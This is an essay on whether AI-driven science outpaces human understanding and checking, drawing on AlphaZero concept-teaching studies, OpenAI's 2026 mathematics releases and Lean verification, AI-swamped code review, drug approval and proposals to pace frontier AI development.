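People sometimes use a discovery without fully understanding why it works. According to Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* (2026), millions of people take the diabetes drug metformin, but researchers still don't fully understand how it works after more than 70 years of use. Its development involved herbal medicine, chemical purification, animal studies and clinical trials. A trial can show that a drug helps without showing why, but chemists will struggle to design a better version without knowing how the drug works.

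In other cases an AI may understand something that people don't. The best candidates are superhuman chess engines, which often choose moves that grandmasters can't fully explain. Players trust the engines because they win. It's debatable whether an engine understands its own moves, because it chooses them partly by searching through a great many positions, and de Regt and Dieks's test of understanding is whether one can manage without exact calculation.

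People may also be capable of understanding a result but lack the time to do so. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries always differ. A person could follow any single step of the computation, but there were far too many to work through by hand. In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) quote the mathematician William Thurston, who thought the proof was controversial mainly because mathematicians wanted to understand why the theorem was true, not because they doubted the proof was correct. They might not have learned why even by reading every case.

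Scientists can find it hard to tell which of these situations they are in. The physicist Mario Krenn uses AI programs to design experiments, and his team usually needs weeks to understand a new design. One program found more than a dozen designs for gravitational-wave detectors that are, in theory, more sensitive than the ones hundreds of researchers had developed over two or three decades. Krenn and Champion (2026) report in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* that after half a year of analysis, Krenn and his collaborators could calculate that the designs worked but couldn't see why. Another year might be enough to understand them, or there may be no simple principle to find.

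### Why discovery might need understanding

The most basic use of understanding is to choose the question. *Artificial intelligence for science* (Battleday and Gershman, 2024) divides research into an "easy problem" and a "hard problem". In the easy problem, such as predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, someone has already specified what to optimise and how to measure success, though solving it can still take an enormous amount of work. The hard problem is to work out what the problem should be.

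Their clearest example is STAHLp, a program that appeared to rediscover oxygen. Its programmers gave it two statements about mercury and the powder now known as mercury oxide. One came from the old theory that heating a metal drives out a substance called phlogiston. The other was Joseph Priestley's observation that the powder breaks down into mercury and a gas. The program detected that the statements were circular and fixed this by adding oxygen to the first one.

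But in the eighteenth century most chemists in continental Europe did not think that air took part in chemical reactions. Antoine Lavoisier had to include air in his account of reactions, develop equipment to measure the densities of different gases, and make the weights before and after a reaction balance. STAHLp's programmers could write down their two statements only because he had already done this work. Battleday and Gershman add that it isn't the kind of work only geniuses do, since every doctoral student has to find a problem worth solving.

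Understanding can also expose a flawed theory that makes good predictions. Astronomers who believed the planets circled the Earth could predict planetary positions well, because they added a small extra circle, an epicycle, whenever a prediction failed. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the rival theory, with the Sun at the centre, was about equally accurate and won because it was simpler. They worry that AI, like epicycles, will make predictions so good that scientists keep a wrong theory for longer. They cite an experiment by Vafa and coauthors in which an AI model trained on ten million orbits predicted orbits extremely well without learning the law of gravity.

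Prediction did more to settle the dispute than their account suggests, but only after some astronomers had taken the simpler theory seriously enough to develop it. Johannes Kepler's elliptical orbits later gave much better predictions than the old system, and Galileo's telescope showed phases of Venus that the old system could not produce.

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, explain why scientists might not notice that they are stuck. A scientist whose AI model is 97% accurate may think she understands the phenomenon better than she does. Researchers may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools handle well. They may also treat AI as neutral, although it reflects its training data and its developers' outlook. Messeri and Crockett fear a period in which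 "we produce more but understand less". Much of their psychological evidence is about people other than scientists, such as internet users who mistake what they can look up for what they know, so it shows that the illusion is common but not how badly it would affect specialists.

Third, understanding lets researchers apply what they learn to new cases. Krenn and colleagues imagine that AI finds the best battery material yet. The material could transform energy storage, but if chemists couldn't apply the principle behind it elsewhere, it wouldn't help them find the next one. By contrast, researchers who simulated sugar chains on the surface of cells noticed recurring patterns, which they named glycoblocks and can now use to design new structures without simulating each one in full.

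Thurston's own career suggests that people may leave a field when results arrive faster than understanding spreads. As a graduate student he worked on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He proved so many of the main theorems that other mathematicians began advising students to avoid the field. Plenty of interesting questions remained, but his papers were hard to follow, and mathematicians get credit for proving theorems, not for understanding somebody else's. Thurston thought neighbouring areas would have advanced much faster if people had stayed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have the same effect if it solves open problems and leaves nobody with a reason to study them.

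### Does the understanding have to be human?

These arguments make a good case that research needs understanding, but not that humans must have it. Thurston understood foliations very well, but the field suffered because other mathematicians didn't share his understanding. This would be less of a problem for AIs doing research, since a new copy can start with everything the original has learned.

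Battleday and Gershman want to study how scientists solve the hard problem so that programmers can build AI that revises its own concepts and problems. They thought the algorithms of 2024 couldn't do this, but they don't claim that the hard problem will always need people. If programmers succeed, their argument gives no reason to expect discovery to slow down when people stop choosing the questions. People might still want to choose, because an AI may not pick the questions that matter to them.

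The evidence from 2026 on whether AI can choose good research problems is mixed. The Anthropic agent that picked out the CRISPR-like enzyme system did more than optimise a fixed target, but the company's scientists had set the general direction. Some of OpenAI's researchers complained that their agents lack research taste. Krenn and Champion describe a project in which more than a hundred research group leaders helped to rate AI-generated ideas. Even with over 4,000 ratings, the project's researchers still can't explain what makes an idea interesting. None of this tests whether AI chooses problems as well as scientists do, and a proper test would be slow because a good problem's value can take years to become clear.

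A commenter on a repost of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that they respond to forecasts about future AI with arguments about the language models of July 2025. This is a fair criticism of the scope of their conclusion. They say that better AI might overcome the tendency to predict without explaining, but they think the industry has little incentive to build it. That incentive looks stronger now that AI companies are running their own laboratories, where relying on a model that only fits past data would waste expensive experiments.

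An AI that formed its own concepts could also notice that a theory was needlessly complicated. Some AI systems form concepts on their own. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from its network, although it had never seen a human game. The orbit model shows that AI systems don't always form such concepts, even when their predictions are excellent.

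Messeri and Crockett argue that more sophisticated AI won't remove the risks they describe, and may make them worse, because scientists will trust it more. They are probably right for as long as human scientists direct the research. If AI systems direct it, the corresponding danger is that identical copies share the same blind spots. People could help because they think differently, but so could AI systems that were trained differently. In that case, the argument supports having a variety of researchers, whether human or AI.

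There is also direct evidence that machines can apply a concept to new cases without human help. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts inside AlphaZero by comparing its preferred line of play in a position with worse lines it had considered. For each comparison, they searched for a simple pattern in the network's internal activity that was stronger in the preferred line. They then collected other positions where the same pattern was stronger in AlphaZero's preferred line, and used some of them to train an earlier, weaker version of the program.

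The weaker version got better at new positions that called for the same concept, and it improved faster than when it trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, it reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training. No person had to understand the concept for this to work. But chess has fixed rules and a clear result, so passing concepts between AIs could be harder in biology, where nobody can quickly check whether a concept is any good.

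### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach such concepts to people. They kept only concepts that the weaker program could learn and that seemed new, meaning that AlphaZero's games captured them better than human games did. Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters. Many of the rejected patterns were probably familiar already or applied to a single position, so this figure doesn't measure how much people could learn from AlphaZero.

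The pupils were four of the world's top grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title. Each studied three or four concepts and saw 36 to 48 puzzles in all. They first tried to find the best move in about four positions per concept. Next they saw the same positions with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated. Finally they tried new positions that called for the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts, so the grandmasters had to work out what the examples had in common. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

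| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One concept involved unusual long-term sacrifices. In one of its puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then moved the bishop back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's defences just enough for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later and gain an advantage. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

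The grandmasters' scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that average and this mix of results imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is probably real, though less certain than the published figure suggests. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it may also have come partly from the grandmasters learning to look for strange moves in general. They had ruled this out for the weaker program by also training it on random positions, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters.

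Very able people can probably learn some of what a superhuman system knows from a few dozen examples. They still missed more than half of the new puzzles, even though they had spent their lives on the game. People had much less success with the gravitational-wave detectors, for which there was no ready-made set of similar examples to learn from.

Krenn and Champion suggest building a "Teacher AI" to help people understand AI discoveries. People learn what a colleague knows by asking questions, not by examining the colleague's brain cells. A Teacher AI would likewise explain a discovery in terms its students could follow, draw diagrams, invent related examples and set exercises to check their understanding. Krenn and Champion knew of no practical work on such a system. Chatbots can already explain textbook science, but a discovery may depend on an idea that has no name yet.

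Krenn and Champion also propose testing whether an AI understands a theory by seeing whether it can teach the theory to somebody else, a test related to Alan Turing's. They suggest this because AI can do exact calculations so easily that it is hard to establish that it is managing without them. In 2022 Krenn and colleagues found no example of a computer that truly understood a piece of science. Some computers revealed things people couldn't observe and others gave people ideas, but in both cases people supplied the understanding. Passing a teaching test would be good evidence of understanding, but failing it would prove little, because an AI might understand something too complicated for any person to learn.

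### The burden of knowledge

Even with a perfect teacher, people need time to learn. The economist Benjamin Jones described this problem in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Researchers respond by training for longer, specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams. But longer training leaves fewer years for research, and specialists find it harder to combine ideas from different fields. This "burden of knowledge", as Jones called it, may be one reason why ideas seem to have become harder to find.

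A simple calculation shows what faster discovery would do. Measure knowledge in years of progress at today's pace, and suppose that a student must learn 60 years' worth to reach the frontier of her field. If she learns seven years' worth in each year of study while the field advances by one, she gains six a year and arrives after ten years. In general,

years of study = backlog / (speed of learning − speed of the field).

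If the field advanced ten times as fast, she would fall another three years' worth of material behind for every year she studied, and would never reach the frontier. A scientist already there would fall behind too.

An AI tutor that doubled a student's learning speed would allow her to reach the frontier in 15 years. Without a tutor, she could get there in ten years by studying only about 44% of the field. These numbers are invented, and the model leaves out the most hopeful possibility, that a better theory can replace a lot of older knowledge. For example, people no longer need to learn epicycles to understand how the planets move. Krenn and Champion give a recent example, Theseus, a program that represents quantum optics experiments as simplified graphs. Physicists can usually understand its designs at once, and have used the ideas in other experiments.

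Working scientists face a similar problem because the number of papers published each year doubles about every 12 years, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, while the time scientists have to read them does not. They cite Chu and Evans, who found that when a field publishes many papers, attention goes to those that are already famous, so it is hard for new ideas to get noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor say that using AI to write more papers is like adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at the toll booth.

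AI researchers would largely escape these problems, since copying them also copies what they know. The burden of knowledge would then slow discovery only where research still had to wait for a person, though it would still limit how much of science people could understand.

### What would remain for people

Ted Chiang described such a world in "Catching Crumbs from the Table", a one-page story published in *Nature* in 2000. The superior researchers in it are genetically modified "metahumans", not machines. No ordinary human has submitted an original paper in 25 years. Some scientists have left the profession, and the rest interpret what the metahumans have found. The narrator takes comfort in knowing that ordinary humans invented the technology that made metahumans possible. Krenn and Champion, who retell the story, think science is close to entering this world. They ask what would motivate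 scientists who had become students for life.

They also expect people to keep setting the broad goals of research, deciding how to divide resources and making sure that discoveries are safe. These choices depend on what people value, so they don't disappear when AI becomes better at science. But Krenn and Champion doubt whether people could judge the safety of ideas they couldn't understand.

The "legibility problem" is Asimov Press's name for the risk that AI's scientific knowledge will become incompatible with human understanding. It concerns what AI produces, not how its neural networks work inside. AI systems doing research and communicating mostly with one another might develop concepts that don't correspond to any of ours, and their discoveries might go unused because no institution could read all their output. Asimov Press wants new archives for AI's findings and systems that explain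 them.

Chess suggests that the period when people and AI do their best work together could be short. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament against grandmasters and supercomputers. By 2017, according to Asimov Press, a human partner added nothing to AlphaZero. Science might take longer to reach that point because, unlike chess, it has no fixed set of rules. Researchers can change the concepts they work with and have to test them against the world.

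People can sometimes deploy discoveries they can't interpret, although Asimov Press claims otherwise. Its own example, metformin, is evidence against the claim, because doctors can prescribe the drug knowing only what dose to give and what usually happens to patients who take it. Similarly, a factory could make an AI-designed battery if it had a recipe to follow and tests showing that the battery was safe. People would need to understand how to use a discovery, which requires much less than understanding why it works, though regulators may ask for more.

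Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the need for human understanding varies between fields. People mostly want a practical result from weather forecasting or the search for new materials, whereas the goal of pure mathematics is understanding. If AI proved a famous conjecture in a way no mathematician could ever follow, mathematicians would know it was true but still lack most of what they had hoped to get from a proof.

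## Are people already the slowest step in checking and using AI's results?

Mathematicians began to face this problem in the autumn of 2026. Mathematics is a good place to look for delays caused by people because it has no laboratory experiments to slow it down.

On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The equations describe how fluids such as air and water flow. The problem is to determine whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly will always keep moving smoothly under these equations, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. In OpenAI's proof, a smooth outside force stirs a fluid at rest into a vortex, which spins ever faster as it narrows. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another model took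 17 hours to translate it into a form that a computer could check, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved. The Clay Institute had not accepted the proof when OpenAI announced it, and its rules require a solution to be broadly accepted by mathematicians two years after publication. Over 8,000 people signed a statement complaining that OpenAI had rushed and left no time to write up the proof properly or cite earlier work, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Two mathematicians accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which it denies.

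On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given its model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science. About 42% of the main results had machine-checked proofs. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

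If each family has one main result, about 216 results had no machine-checked proof. If a specialist needed a month to check each one, checking them all would take 18 years of work. At three hours each, all 4,000 attempts would take about 1.4 years of computing if run one after another, but OpenAI could run them at the same time. Specialists can also work in parallel, but few people know any one of these subjects well enough to check the results.

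### What a proof checker establishes

OpenAI used Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A computer checks that each step follows from earlier ones, so nobody has to read the proof to know it is valid. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a step, but a finished proof contains none. Quartz (2026) reports that there were none in the proofs of ten results OpenAI published in August. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of those results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In October the company released results at different stages of checking, and a representative said about half had been published without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

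Lean checks a proof only against the statement written in Lean. Epoch AI, which uses Lean to test AI systems on open problems, notes that a proof is reliable only if that statement is right. AI wrote 18 of Epoch AI's 68 statements, and Epoch AI warns that errors may remain.

In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula copied from a paper may change its meaning. The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* explains that the outside force in the Navier–Stokes problem has to stay smooth because an infinite force could easily produce an infinite speed. If the Lean statement left out that condition, a valid proof could be worthless. But checking the statement and its definitions is usually much less work than checking the proof, and it takes no longer when the proof is longer.

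A valid proof may also repeat a known result, which Lean would not detect. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager said that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

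The 17 hours for Navier–Stokes suggest that AI can do much of the translation into Lean. But some proofs are probably harder to translate, since OpenAI did not translate them all before the release. Some of the untranslated proofs may use mathematics that nobody has yet written in Lean, or have gaps that translation would expose.

### What mathematicians have done with the results

By late November mathematicians had reached few firm verdicts on the results that Lean hadn't checked. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will have errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 number theory manuscripts. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University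 of Connecticut found even the 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming.

IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that an independent advisory group, which OpenAI consulted about the release, has not endorsed the findings. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that the group had confirmed them, which seems inconsistent with how many results still lacked a full check. Sutherland told Scientific American that people should also treat OpenAI's claims about *how* its model solved the problems as unverified until others can use the model. Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing where it came from, but the proof doesn't show how much help the model had.

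Some of the manuscripts are hard even for specialists to follow. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing AI slop, but Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release marked the start of a new era for mathematics.

How much these complaints matter depends on what mathematics is for. William Thurston argued in his 1994 essay "On proof and progress in mathematics" that theorems and proofs are valuable mainly because they contribute to human understanding. His early theorems on foliations had driven other people out of the field, so when he later developed his theory of three-dimensional spaces, he put much of his effort into explaining the background and ways of thinking behind it. Many other mathematicians went on to prove results of their own.

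People are clearly the slowest step by Thurston's standard, and OpenAI's offer to pay for workshops on the results is meant to speed them up. But a computer scientist or another AI that only needs a theorem to be true can use it as soon as Lean has checked it. People's limited time therefore slows the growth of human understanding much more than it slows growth in the number of proven theorems.

### Code that nobody reads

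Software companies have had longer to adjust. Programmers usually submit a change as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling pull requests per engineer. Among the 564 developers with enough data, the average rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The study's main estimate of the effect of AI itself is smaller, at 1.46-fold, because other things at the company changed in the same months.

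The company also had more developers by then, so the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. Review changed as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Together, these shares and the 3.1-fold rise imply that the number of pull requests no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The number with a written human comment grew about 1.7-fold, barely more than the number of reviewers did. So each reviewer did about as much careful reviewing as before, and the extra pull requests went to AI or were approved without comment.

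We would expect this if human attention had become the scarce input. Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval than others of similar size by the same author. Output still doubled, because the company stopped requiring a person to review everything.

It's unclear what the company lost by this. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and bug fixes were no more likely than new features to follow an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss unnoticed defects and code that will be hard to maintain. If reviewers catch fewer faults, the faults may also take longer to find.

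Public code projects show a smaller change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, the same as in early 2024. The review rates for these and for AI-written pull requests typically differed by about eight percentage points, but the difference disappeared after weighting by contributor. For people who run fleets of AI agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before the agents arrived, to below 30%. Because their rate was already low, AI explains only part of the current low rate.

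Handing review to AI may save people less time than it seems to. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that AI review improved quality and speed, yet those who used it reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who didn't. AI review could still be helping if the most overloaded teams are the most likely to adopt it.

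### More papers, the same number of referees

Scientists check one another's papers through peer review, in which a journal asks a few specialists, usually unpaid, to judge a manuscript. The number of manuscripts is growing. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) describes a study by Kusumegi and coauthors of three websites where researchers post papers before review. Researchers who adopted language models posted 36% more papers on the site used mainly for physics, mathematics and computing, 53% more on the biology site, and 60% more on the social science site.

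If every scientist wrote 50% more papers and journals still required the same number of reviews per paper, each scientist would have to do 50% more reviewing. Editors could reject more papers without review, but language models make this harder, because a weak paper can now be as well written as a strong one. Kusumegi and coauthors fear that editors will rely more on the fame of authors and their universities. Agrawal and colleagues think AI-assisted reviews may be making matters worse. But they describe an overwhelmed review system only as a risk, and an increase in papers doesn't by itself show that review has become slower or less accurate.

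Hao and coauthors found a much larger gap in their 2026 *Nature* study of 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received 4.8 times as many citations. Some of this gap probably reflects who chooses to use AI. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers who adopted AI early were already far more productive than the rest.

The *Nature* study's findings about what happens after publication are more worrying. Besides the narrowing of topics by nearly 5%, it found 22% less engagement among papers that follow up a piece of AI-assisted research. Scientists may be working on the same popular problems without building on one another's results. However, Kusumegi and coauthors found that people who search with AI draw on a wider range of earlier work, so the evidence on narrowing is mixed.

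### Better search and unchanged judgment

Agrawal and colleagues offer a model of why AI might speed up some parts of science and leave people as the constraint on others. They divide research into four stages and multiply the productivity of each:

research productivity = α × β × γ × δ.

Here α measures how often a team finds a good question, and β measures how readily it finds a promising idea by combining existing ones. γ is the chance that a design the team picks for testing will succeed, and δ is the number of tests each scientist can run in a given time. In drug discovery, the question might be how to block a harmful protein, the idea might be a type of molecule that could block it, and the design might be one particular molecule.

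AI helps most by raising γ, the chance that a tested design works, because it can search a huge number of possible designs if it has enough data to learn from. A team needs 1/γ tests on average to find a working design, so raising γ from one in a thousand to one in a hundred cuts the average from 1,000 tests to 100.

Whether research would then go ten times as fast depends on what happens to the scientists who no longer have to run tests. In the model, a team has just enough scientists to test every idea it produces. With better search, the team needs only a tenth of its scientists, but it doesn't make discoveries any more often because it has no more questions or ideas than before. The total rate of discovery rises tenfold only if the other nine-tenths form new teams that find equally good questions and ideas.

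Finding those questions and ideas depends heavily on what Agrawal and colleagues call judgment, the ability to see what matters and why. They think people also need judgment to rank AI's suggestions and interpret test results. They cite a study by Cavalli in which specialist laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold began predicting protein structures, because they needed people to test and interpret the predictions.

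The model assumes that people will keep the advantage in judgment for the next ten years or so. One of the supporting examples was already weakening when the paper was written. The paper uses the ARC puzzles, in which a solver has to work out a rule from a few examples, to illustrate what AI finds hard, and predicts that a gap with people will persist. It reports that on the version released in 2025, the best AI scores rose from the low single digits to 54.2% by January 2026, against 60% for an individual person. Puzzles are much easier to score than research questions, so this doesn't show that AI has good scientific judgment. But the model describes AI as a tool for scientists, so it doesn't cover what would limit an AI that could also choose the questions.

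### Checking without people

AI reviewers are the most obvious way to check more results without more people. Suppose one reviewer catches 90% of serious errors. Adding a second, equally accurate reviewer would leave 1% of the errors if its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, but 10% if it missed the same ones. Reviewers based on the same model as the author are the least likely to catch the author's errors.

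Small error rates matter more as results build on one another. If 1% of results are wrong and a new one depends on 100 of them, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The sign error in OpenAI's release spread from one manuscript to two others. Proof checkers bring the rate of invalid steps close to zero, which lets AI build long chains of results without waiting for people.

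Where no such checker exists, people can still check a random sample. If they examine 100 results and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%, whether AI has produced a thousand results or a million. However, sampling can't reveal which of the unchecked results are wrong, so it suits uses where a few failures do little harm.

People can also check some results by using them. If AI finds a faster way to train a model, a developer can run it and time it. Such tests cover only the conditions that people try, so a program may pass every test and still have a flaw that an attacker finds later.

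| Type of result | Cheapest check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof written in Lean | A computer checks every step | A statement that doesn't mean what people intended |
| Faster algorithm | Run it and time it | Failure on larger or unusual problems |
| Ordinary software | Automated tests and AI review | Security flaws, or a program that doesn't meet users' needs |
| New material or device | Make one and measure it | Wear over years of use |
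| Medicine | A clinical trial | Rare or late side effects |
| Historical or philosophical argument | Specialists read it and weigh the evidence | Errors that specialists share |

Mathematics, algorithms and some software are therefore the fields where AI could go furthest without people checking each result. Materials and medicines need physical tests, which usually take longer than it takes people to read the results. A referee may spend weeks on a paper about a drug whose trials took years, so faster refereeing would save little time.

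People are most likely to be the slowest step when results are arguments that machines can't test and that don't require long experiments. Much of economic theory, history and philosophy is like this, as is mathematics that nobody has translated into the proof-checking language Lean. AI could write a thousand explanations of the fall of Rome in an afternoon, and AI reviewers could rank them, but historians would have to read many of them before they knew whether to trust the ranking.

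## Would societies hold discovery to a pace they can understand?

Anyone can use an AI's theorem once a computer has checked it, but a company can't sell an AI-designed medicine until a regulator agrees that it works and is safe enough. People impose this wait on medicines because they want to judge them before taking them. They could impose similar waits on other technologies, even if discovery could continue without human involvement.

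Slow institutions delay technologies that need approval before use, such as new medicines, but not those that are legal until a legislature or court restricts them, as new AI models are in most places. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree.

Some dangerous industries, including British nuclear power, have to make a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a particular installation is safe enough. Inspectors can't properly accept one unless they can follow the argument. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that developers shouldn't train an AI system without a strong case that it would stay under human control, according to ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs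 Sam Altman*.

Liability applies after harm has occurred, but it gives companies a reason to understand their products before selling them, because a company that fails to take reasonable care may have to compensate the victims. Governments can remove this pressure when they want a technology sooner. In 1957 the US Congress capped what nuclear operators would pay after an accident, and in 2020 the US government protected makers of Covid vaccines from most lawsuits. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable even if they comply with every safety law, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

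### How a medicine gets approved in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug in the United States. The main steps are as follows:

| Step | Usual time | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to test the drug on people | 30 days | Checking the laboratory data | An ethics committee decides whether the risk to volunteers is acceptable |
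| Clinical trials | Several years | Designing trials and finding patients | Patients' bodies have to respond |
| Checking that the application is complete | 60 days | Nearly all of it | Very little |
| Reviewing the evidence | 10 months, or 6 for priority drugs | Reading the application and reanalysing the data | Officials weigh the benefits against the harms |
| Public meeting of outside experts, for some drugs, during the review | At least 15 days' notice | Preparing summaries | Experts and patients read the evidence and raise objections |

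AI could do most of the reading and calculation. It could estimate that a cancer drug adds three months of life on average and causes nerve damage in one patient in ten, but people would still have to decide whether the extra time justifies the risk. Ethics committees and public meetings exist mainly so that people can make such judgments and others can challenge them.

Shortening the review would speed up any single drug only modestly. If the trials take four years and the review takes one, cutting the review to six weeks brings the drug to patients after about 4.1 years instead of five. The number of drugs would be a bigger problem. The FDA has recently approved about 50 new drugs a year, so ten times as many would mean about two decisions every working day. Officials could hire many more people to judge the evidence or give each drug less human attention.

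The FDA can already move much faster than usual without AI. It granted emergency authorisation to Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid vaccine 21 days after the companies applied on 20 November 2020. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats even this as slow, since the key public meeting took place almost a month after the companies announced their results, possibly because the meeting was announced 15 days in advance. But officials were analysing the data during the same weeks, so dropping the notice period might have saved little time. An emergency authorisation also requires less evidence than a full approval.

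The best-known case for waiting is thalidomide, a sedative that damaged more than 10,000 babies around the world. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, received the American application in 1960 and kept asking for better evidence of safety. She didn't know that the drug harmed unborn children, but because of her questions it was still off the American market when doctors in other countries found out. Kelsey only had to notice that the evidence was inadequate, which is easier than understanding how a drug acts. American law today requires proof that a drug is safe and effective but no explanation of how it works. Drug approval therefore holds medicine to a pace at which people can judge the results, even if nobody fully understands them.

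### The last century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine every development from 1925 to 2025 happening in the decade after 1925, to show how a tenfold speedup in technology would affect decisions. In this timeline, astronauts land on the moon in mid-1929, less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the United States tests an atomic bomb about 200 days later.

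In October 1962 President Kennedy had 13 days to resolve the Cuban missile crisis. In the compressed century, the crisis would last 31 hours, and he would have 20 minutes to answer a Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that they would probably have taken a far riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

The danger comes from technology speeding up while people don't. If both sped up tenfold, history would follow the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an equivalent of this mismatch, in which technology advances at its historical rate but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules, such as elections and terms of office, and learn slowly from mistakes.

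During the Cuban missile crisis, American leaders faced a deadline they couldn't extend, because the Soviet Union was getting its missiles in Cuba ready to fire. Most discoveries set no such deadline. If AI designed a hundred new medicines tomorrow, regulators could take a year to review them. The delay would harm patients, but it wouldn't make the regulators' decisions worse. Slow human decisions therefore limit the pace of technology when people can refuse to proceed until they are ready. When a rival or an accident can force the decision, technology advances at the same pace and people make worse decisions.

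### What the calls for pacing ask for

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Fortune, 2026). The signers think society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). The letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes, and it doesn't say when anyone should use the tools.

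Amodei wanted the companies to start slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published that September, he proposed three steps:

- Every leading AI company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check its safety practices.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
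- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

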